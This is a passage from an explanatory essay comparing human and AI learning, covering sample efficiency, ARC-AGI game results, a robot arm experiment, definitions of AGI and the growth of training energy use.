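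A child hears fewer than 100 million words by age 13, according to the estimate used by BabyLM, a competition to train language models on a similar amount of text. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or more than 100,000 times as many words. Children also see, touch and ask questions, and they are born with a bias shaped by evolution, while the model's training text covered far more subjects than any child hears about. Even so, few researchers would say that these differences explain the whole gap.

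Once trained, a model can learn a new task from much less data. The third ARC-AGI test consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and goal by acting. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation says that Astra used actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. MindStudio points out that Astra had an adapter that preserved its reasoning between steps, which older models lacked, and that the foundation doesn't regard a near-perfect score as proof of general intelligence. The result is still evidence that training on an enormous amount of data can produce an agent that then needs little experience in an unfamiliar environment, much as evolution did.

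A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a transistor on a chip can switch billions of times a second. Jerome Feldman observed in the 1980s that people still recognise a picture in about half a second, which leaves time for only about 100 neural steps in a row. The brain therefore has to do most of its work in parallel.

This makes machines much faster than people at working with text, but people are faster with physical objects. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) describes an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra controlled robotic arms to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, with a median time of 16.6 minutes and an average processing cost of $164. With new control software that let the model send several commands without waiting for another reply, it succeeded in all 10 attempts, and the time fell to 4 minutes and the cost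 to about $13. A person needs a few seconds. Such a system is too slow to directly control a parcel robot that has to make one grasp a second, however good its plans are, but engineers might use it to train a smaller, faster controller.

### Is efficiency now the bottleneck?

These examples can be read as evidence that very different designs reach high generality. A brain is made of slow living tissue, uses little energy and keeps learning, while a language model runs on fast chips, uses a great deal of power and mostly stops changing after training. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (One Useful Thing), Ethan Mollick defines AGI as matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done with a computer. He judges that Fable 5.2 is "almost" there, with large gaps in some areas. Van Rooij and Guest, who call such systems decoys, would reject even the claim that it is close.

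Brains and language models are not fully independent designs. Both store what they learn in a huge number of adjustable connections, and language models learned mainly from human writing. Their success shows that a second kind of machine can acquire much of human ability once humans have it. We don't know whether language models could have acquired that ability without humans.

Bennett argues that sample and energy efficiency have replaced hardware as the main bottlenecks. He reasons that if two learners see the same three examples of someone repairing a table, the more sample-efficient one will also be able to repair something the other can't, such as a chair. He concluded in 2025 that models built by scaling up approximation struggle with novelty "and always will". Astra's results on unfamiliar games are strong evidence against the "always", unless its reasoning steps count as a different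 method.

The argument about energy is stronger. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* quotes estimates that the computing used to train leading language models grows about fivefold a year, while the energy efficiency of AI supercomputers improves only 1.34-fold. At those rates, the energy needed for a training run would grow three- to fourfold a year. Such growth can't last long. Starting from Grok 4 in 2025, even threefold growth would bring a single run in 2030 to about 75 terawatt-hours, roughly a quarter of the electricity Britain uses in a year.

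But this limits how fast the highest level of ability can rise, which is separate from the energy needed for a level that some system has already reached. Djordjevic similarly puts capability and efficiency on separate scales. The resources needed for a fixed level of ability have been falling much faster than better hardware alone would allow, so an agent that needs a data centre one year may fit on a desk a few years later. It is harder to save on samples when each one takes real time to collect, as when a laboratory agent has to wait three weeks for cells to grow.
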